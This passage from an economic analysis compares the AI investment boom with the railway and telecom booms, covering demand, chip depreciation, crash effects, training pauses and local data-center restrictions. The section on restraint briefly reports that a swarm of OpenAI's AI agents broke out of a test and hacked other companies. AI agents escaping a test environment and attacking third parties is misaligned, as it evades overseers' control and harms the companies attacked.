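| Investors' losses | Railway shares fell by about two-thirds from 1845 to 1850 | About $2 trillion of market value by 2002, and dozens of bankruptcies | US chip shares fell about 40% from their peak |
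| What remained in use | A network that had grown from about 2,000 miles to 6,000 | 5% of fiber in 2001, and nearly all of it a decade later | Not yet known |

Relative to the economy, the AI boom is already about twice the size of the telecom boom and a third the size of the railway boom. If it grows 77 percent a year, it would match the railway boom in about two years. These comparisons are approximate because the figures for output are rough, especially for the 1840s, and the hyperscalers do some of their building outside the United States.

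False information about demand helped cause the telecom crash. Companies built networks believing that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. According to Dubach, the researcher Andrew Odlyzko traced this claim to misleading statements by the telecom company WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNET, and found that traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only eightfold at the actual one.

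Demand for AI is much better documented than demand for fiber was in the dot-com era. Anthropic has published its sales and had customers waiting for capacity, whereas telecom companies had 95 percent of their fiber unused. An analyst quoted by Investing News Network argued in March that this documented demand separates the AI boom from the dot-com era.

Busy chips are weaker evidence of demand than busy fiber would have been. Anthropic uses most of its compute for training, research and internal work that may not pay off. Idle fiber is obvious to its owner, but chips running experiments for a model that nobody will buy look fully used until the model comes out.

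Customers are queuing now, but future sales may also not be enough to cover the investment. According to Dubach, the consulting firm Bain calculates that AI companies need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to cover their investment, and that even very fast adoption would bring in only $1.2 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $131 billion a year in late 2026. If AI revenue came only from these two companies, it would have to grow by 74 percent a year for four years to reach $1.2 trillion, or almost double every year to reach $2 trillion. They grew faster than that in 2026, but few companies keep up such growth for long.

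The earlier booms proved useful in the end because their assets lasted. Railway lines and fiber were still usable if customers took ten years to arrive, but AI chips will be out of date well before then. The longer-lasting building and power equipment make up only a little over a third of a site's upfront cost. Alphabet's spending is split similarly. About 65 percent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment that it expects to use for six years. An AI crash would therefore destroy more of what investors paid for than the telecom crash did.

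A crash would also make the next round of building cheaper. When a builder goes bankrupt, its creditors sell the site for whatever it will fetch. A developer that pays $19 billion for a site that cost $38 billion gets twice as much compute per dollar, so p in the loop equation doubles. Railway passengers and internet users benefited from earlier booms in the same way, at the investors' expense. Surviving AI developers could probably resume training on the cheap capacity as long as they still had customers, but investors who had lost money would be slower to come back.

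### Deliberate restraint

A developer that pauses training keeps its chips and customers, but its models stop improving for a while, so *a* grows more slowly in the loop equation. Governments can also restrain the industry by limiting where companies may build.

A cautious developer can pause training or hold back a model, and OpenAI reportedly did both in 2026. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after a swarm of its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked other companies. In late September it paused training again, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

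The effect on revenue is hard to isolate. OpenAI's revenue stalled in October and November, when the shelved model should have come out, but the poor reception of GPT-6.2 reportedly explains most of the stall. The price war and stronger competition from Anthropic may also have contributed.

If AI revenue triples each year and better models cause all of the growth, a two-week delay in better models would leave revenue about 4 percent lower than it would have been, and a three-month delay would leave it 24 percent lower. These are rough upper limits, though a developer that pauses alone could lose more because its customers can move to rivals. If all developers paused together, customers would have no better model to switch to.

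A pause in research can raise revenue at first if customers are waiting for capacity, because the developer can use idle training chips to serve them. If Anthropic moved a tenth of its total compute from research to serving customers, the share used for customers would rise from 27 to 37 percent, enough to increase sales by over a third. If it couldn't reuse the chips this way, stopping all research for two weeks would leave it paying for unused compute worth about $1.1 billion at 2026 rates.

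Talk of slowing AI development hurt chip shares only briefly in September. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, and the heads of other AI companies agreed. On the next trading day Nvidia fell 3 percent, Intel 6 percent and SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, 11 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Amodei's call did not cause all of these declines, since investors also expected the US central bank to raise interest rates that week, according to Mint's *US market crash*. Chip shares recovered within about a week.

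Spending plans hardly changed after Amodei's call. Six weeks later, the four hyperscalers still planned to spend at least $720 billion in 2026, and Microsoft's small cut was due to late deliveries. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis had predicted this in the Los Angeles Times, reasoning that companies could keep serving customers with current models during a pause.

Some investors think a slower pace would help the industry's finances. Billy Leung, an investment strategist, argues that it would give companies more time to earn money from what they have already built (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*). The argument works if all the leading developers slow down, since a model that stays ahead for a year instead of six months has twice as long to pay back its training cost. It works less well for a developer whose compute commitments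 assume fast growth, because the payments fall due on the same dates even if growth slows.

Restraint from outside may matter more. In the November elections, voters favored restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to JM Financial. Such rules raise building costs and delay income. If the data center in the earlier example opens a year late, investors who want a 10 percent return will pay $28.5 billion for it instead of $31.3 billion, even if demand is as they expected. Companies that already own working data centers would lose much less, and might gain, because a shortage of new sites would let them charge higher rents.
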